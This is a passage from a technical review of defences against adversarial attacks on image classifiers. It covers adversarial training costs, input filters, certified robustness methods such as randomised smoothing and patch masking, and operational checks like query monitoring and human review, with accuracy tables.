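For ImageNet, researchers usually allow changes of only 4 steps. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give these accuracies for four networks with adversarial training:

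| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

With 1,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is enough to make the order of the last two uncertain but not the lead of the two larger networks over the smaller ones. The larger networks also had longer and more elaborate training than the ResNet-101, so size may not explain the whole gap between them.

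### The accuracy lost on ordinary images

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without saying how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled this gap for 186 networks listed on RobustBench:

| Test set and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average loss against a matching ordinary network | Average loss against the best ordinary network |
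|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8 steps | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8 steps | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4 steps | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The third column is the closest estimate of how much accuracy the training itself removes. In the first row, errors on ordinary images rise from about 5 in 100 to more than 12. About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact design. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss shrank to 14.0 points. The ImageNet matches were all exact already.

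The last column instead shows how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing a robust network over the best one available. That gap also reflects differences in design and training data.

These averages include designs from 2018 onwards, so they overstate how much accuracy the newest networks lose on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks trail the best ordinary one by 5.9 points on average. The current leader is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network in RobustBench's own list, but this gap understates the loss because the leader is a larger network and was trained on 300 million extra images, which might also have improved an ordinary network.

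The protection is also narrow. In the tests described earlier, adversarial training on small pixel changes gave no extra protection against the worst brightness or contrast setting, and made ResNet-50 easier to fool with coarse changes of shape alone. Training on the manipulation that the attacker will use works better, as it did for chip layouts, but the developer has to know which manipulation that will be. Talluri describes a proposal, continual adaptive robustness, in which developers keep updating a defence as new kinds of attack appear.

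### Filtering the picture first

An input filter changes every picture before the classifier reads it, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. *Feature Squeezing*, from 2017, used two simple kinds of filter. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, and smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighbours. The method also flagged a picture as suspect if filtering changed the classifier's output a lot. In 2018 Chuan Guo and colleagues tested filters on ImageNet photographs, including JPEG compression and methods that rebuild the picture from parts of it. They reported their best defence stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones.

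Simple arithmetic suggests why rounding pixel values helps less than one might expect. Rounding 256 brightness levels to 8 puts the levels about 36 steps apart. If an attacker moves every pixel by 8 steps, rounding removes most of the changes, but about 22% of the pixels (8/36) cross into the next level and move by 36 steps. The average change is still 8 steps per pixel, so a linear classifier's score falls by about as much as it would have without rounding.

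This assumes that pixel values are spread evenly over the range, as they roughly are in many photographs. In MNIST digits, nearly all pixels are close to pure black or white and far from the threshold where they would round to a different value, so rounding removes small changes. Good results on digits therefore don't reliably predict how the same filter will perform on photographs.

The larger problem was that the early tests mostly used attackers who didn't plan for the filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that attacks using BPDA, the workaround for blocked gradients, cut accuracy with Guo's filters to 0%. Better attacks have also reduced the measured protection of newer filters such as DiffPure.

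Filters can damage ordinary pictures too. A median filter over a 3 by 3 square erases any line one pixel wide, because only three of the nine pixels in the square belong to the line. It also removes isolated specks, which is useful when a faulty sensor produces them.

Filtering has succeeded most clearly at repairing the pixels that resizing will sample, because the operator knows in advance that an attacker must change those pixels. When an attacker spreads small changes over the whole picture, the operator doesn't know which pixels to repair, so a buyer should assume a filter gives no protection until someone has tested it by attacking the filter and the classifier together.

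### Proving that a label can't change

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the label the classifier gives a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and can certify. It is a lower limit on robustness, and accuracy under an attack is an upper limit.

For one 2020 network on RobustBench, the lower and upper limits on robust accuracy nearly meet. With changes of up to 8 steps, 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 images are proven to stay correctly classified, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correctly classified. The network's robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

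Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier, scales to much larger networks. An attacker who shifts the picture slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and only a limited share of the votes can change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit. The label can't change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

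R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With the same σ, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 would give R = 1.16.

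The formula makes no assumption about the network, so it works for large ones. But nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the software estimates them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a 2019 graphics card. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies agree. More noise extends the limit but also hides the picture's content, and clean accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

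Later work recovered much of that accuracy by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. This is an input filter again, but the proof now covers the filter too. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the cleaning model misestimates the noise, which leaves distortions in the cleaned images. They searched for the noise that caused the most harmful distortions and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

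Another method certifies labels without adding noise. If a perturbation can change a two-class score by at most K times the perturbation's L2 norm, a margin of m guarantees the label for any perturbation smaller than m/K. For a linear classifier, K is the length of the weight vector, and m/K is the same distance to the boundary as before. For a deep network, K is the product of the bounds for its layers, which is usually far too large to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep K at 1 by building the network from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations. One pass through the network then gives both the label and a deterministic certificate.

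The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the clean accuracy of the same model in brackets:

| L2 radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing with cleaning, 2025 | LipNeXt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | – | – | 41.2% (57.0%) |
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) | – |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested certification on only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Their improvement over the previous version of the method, from 59% to 64%, could be due to chance, but the improvement since 2019 is too large for that. LipNeXt is well behind at a radius of 1.0, but it avoids the thousands of passes per picture that smoothing needs for a certificate.

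Faster smoothing may narrow that difference. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It also reports certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. A gain this large warrants checking whether the guarantee holds for the network itself or only for the approximation.

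All these radii are small compared with the attacks in earlier tests. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The same norm spread evenly over all 150,528 input features of an ImageNet network changes each by about two thirds of a step. A radius of about 6 would be needed to cover the usual ImageNet limit of 4 steps per feature.

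The same caution applies to smaller pictures. Hu and colleagues certify 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.14, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%. The certified figure isn't directly comparable with the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench, because a radius of 0.14 allows only about two thirds of a step per feature, while the RobustBench attacks may use 8. At three times the radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%.

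### Proofs for a few pixels or a patch

Defending against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount requires a different kind of certificate. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a method that keeps a small number, k, of randomly chosen pixels, hides the rest, and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed only a few pixels, most of the random selections contain none of them, so those votes stay the same.

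The share of votes that an attacker can affect is at most the chance that a selection includes an altered pixel. For a picture of d pixels, r of them altered, this is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. The label is safe if the winning share minus Δ is still above one half. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 45 of them kept and 8 altered, Δ is 0.378. A digit therefore needs at least 87.8% of the votes to earn a certificate. With 12 altered pixels Δ passes 0.5, so no digit could earn one.

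Keeping fewer pixels would extend the guarantee but give the classifier less information. It classified about 97% of digits correctly with 45 pixels and about 32% with 5. With 45 pixels, Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the test digits against any change to 8 pixels. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 pixels.

The attack by Balkanski and colleagues on black-and-white digits usually needed to change no more than seven pixels, fewer than the eight that the method is proven to withstand. In tests with actual attacks, the method exceeded this guarantee, and the median digit withstood changes to 31 pixels. Changing that many pixels may also change the correct label, since Tramèr and colleagues turned many digits into others by changing about 26.

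Levine and Feizi also made sure that the filler for hidden pixels couldn't look like part of the picture. They gave the network two numbers for each grey pixel, its value s and 1 − s. Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real shade can produce.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a later method, Box-NN, whose certificates don't depend on random sampling. It did better than randomised ablation at most budgets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but was somewhat less accurate at the smallest ones.

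For a patch, which changes many neighbouring pixels, the defence masks one area of the picture at a time. If a mask hides the whole patch, the result is the same as masking the original picture, so the attacker cannot influence the classifier's answer. PatchCleanser, a leading defence of this type, places masks in enough positions that at least one must hide the patch, then applies further masks if the answers disagree. It can certify a picture if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal reported 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the picture, or about 32 by 32 pixels.

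Newer defences use the same approach. *CertMask* (2025) looks for the best arrangement of masks and tests it against patches covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies only that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few guesses. It still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96. An older masking method had the best certified accuracy for the top guess alone, but was less accurate on unaltered pictures.

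These proofs hold only for a patch of known shape and limited size. The thin strokes in *STROKE* covered no more area than such a patch, but they were scattered across the image, so a certificate for a single square patch wouldn't apply to them.

### Checks around the model

An operator can also accept that the classifier will sometimes fail and try to catch the failures.

**Query monitoring** looks for accounts that send many similar pictures. It is suited to detecting attacks that search by trial and error, such as *STROKE*. It can't detect work an attacker does on a substitute model, and a single cropped or inverted picture provides little evidence of an attack. Before relying on it, an operator should measure how many trial-and-error attacks it stops and how many ordinary users it blocks.

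**A second reader** helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If an attack fools each of two classifiers on 20% of pictures and the errors are unrelated, it fools both on 4%. If both learned the same fragile patterns, the figure could stay close to 20%. GPT-4, a very different kind of model, correctly labelled 44% of the attacked pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. This is probably the favourable case, because the attack wasn't aimed at GPT-4. The attack on the bank's cheque software was harder to withstand because it was aimed at both of the software's readers.

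A second sensor can give more protection if it measures something a picture lacks. A flat figure of a person may fool a camera, but a depth sensor should register it as flat. The benefit depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. A car that stops whenever either sensor reports a person would still stop for the flat figure.

**Human review** catches errors that no person would make, and robust networks still make many of them. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures to which two robust classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people then chose between the two labels for each picture. Each classifier matched an individual person's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's at least 85% of the time.

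The first of those results is partly built into the test. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each human answer and their average agreement had to be 50%. A fairer comparison used 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. A human reviewer therefore adds information that another robust network may not.

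Human reviewers also make mistakes. On the pictures that fooled Bartoldson's network, the three team members were right about 64% of the time on average, calculated from the published totals. Those pictures were only 32 pixels a side, and larger ones should be easier to judge. The main limit is time, since reviewing 10,000 pictures at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours. Most services can therefore send reviewers only the doubtful cases.

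**Refusal at low confidence** is the usual way to choose those cases. It works best when a manipulation weakens the evidence for every class, as dimming tends to do. It works badly when the attack pushes the network towards a confident error, as with Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits, or when the network's uncertainty is a poor predictor of error, as with unfamiliar stroke widths.

Classifiers that can abstain also leave some unaltered pictures unlabelled. The smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues returns no label when the vote among noisy copies of a picture is too close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of unaltered pictures. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1% but took a hundred times the computation. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could make the classifier abstain often. If a content filter publishes unlabelled pictures, an abstention is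 as useful to the attacker as a wrong label. If the filter holds them for review, the attacker can still overwhelm the reviewers.

### Matching defences to manipulations

The table shows how these defences perform against the five manipulations. A question mark means the evidence is missing. The table leaves out training on dimmed pictures and removing a network's biases, two remedies for value scaling described earlier.

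| Defence | Small pixel changes | Value scaling | Feature deletion | Width and shape | Resizing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on small changes | Strong, but only near the trained budget | Little for brightness and contrast | Bias from black squares remains; chosen deletions ? | Mixed: helps with fine changes, can hurt with coarse ones | None |
| Input filters | Little once the attack includes the filter | ? | Removes lone specks; chosen deletions ? | Can erase thin strokes | Strong if it repairs the sampled pixels, weak for hidden text |
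| Smoothing or LipNeXt | Proof for small L2 norms | Proof for very slight shifts only | Proof for about one pixel at radius 1.0 | No proof for a whole stroke | None |
| Randomised ablation | No proof if every pixel changes | No proof | Proof for a few pixels | Proof for a few flipped pixels | None |
| Masking | No proof if every pixel changes | No proof | Proof for one small patch | Proof only inside one small patch | None if the whole picture changes |
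| Query monitoring | Can catch searches, not transferred images | ? | Can catch searches | Can catch searches | Can catch probing of the settings |
| Second reader or sensor | Corrected 44% of errors in one test | ? | ? | Attack still succeeded on 17% of cheques | ? |
| Human review | Corrected about 64% of errors in one small test | ? | ? | ? | Needs the small picture as well as the original |
| Refusal at low confidence | Weak against confident errors | Can catch strong dimming | ? | Weak for unfamiliar stroke widths | Weak, because the small picture looks normal |
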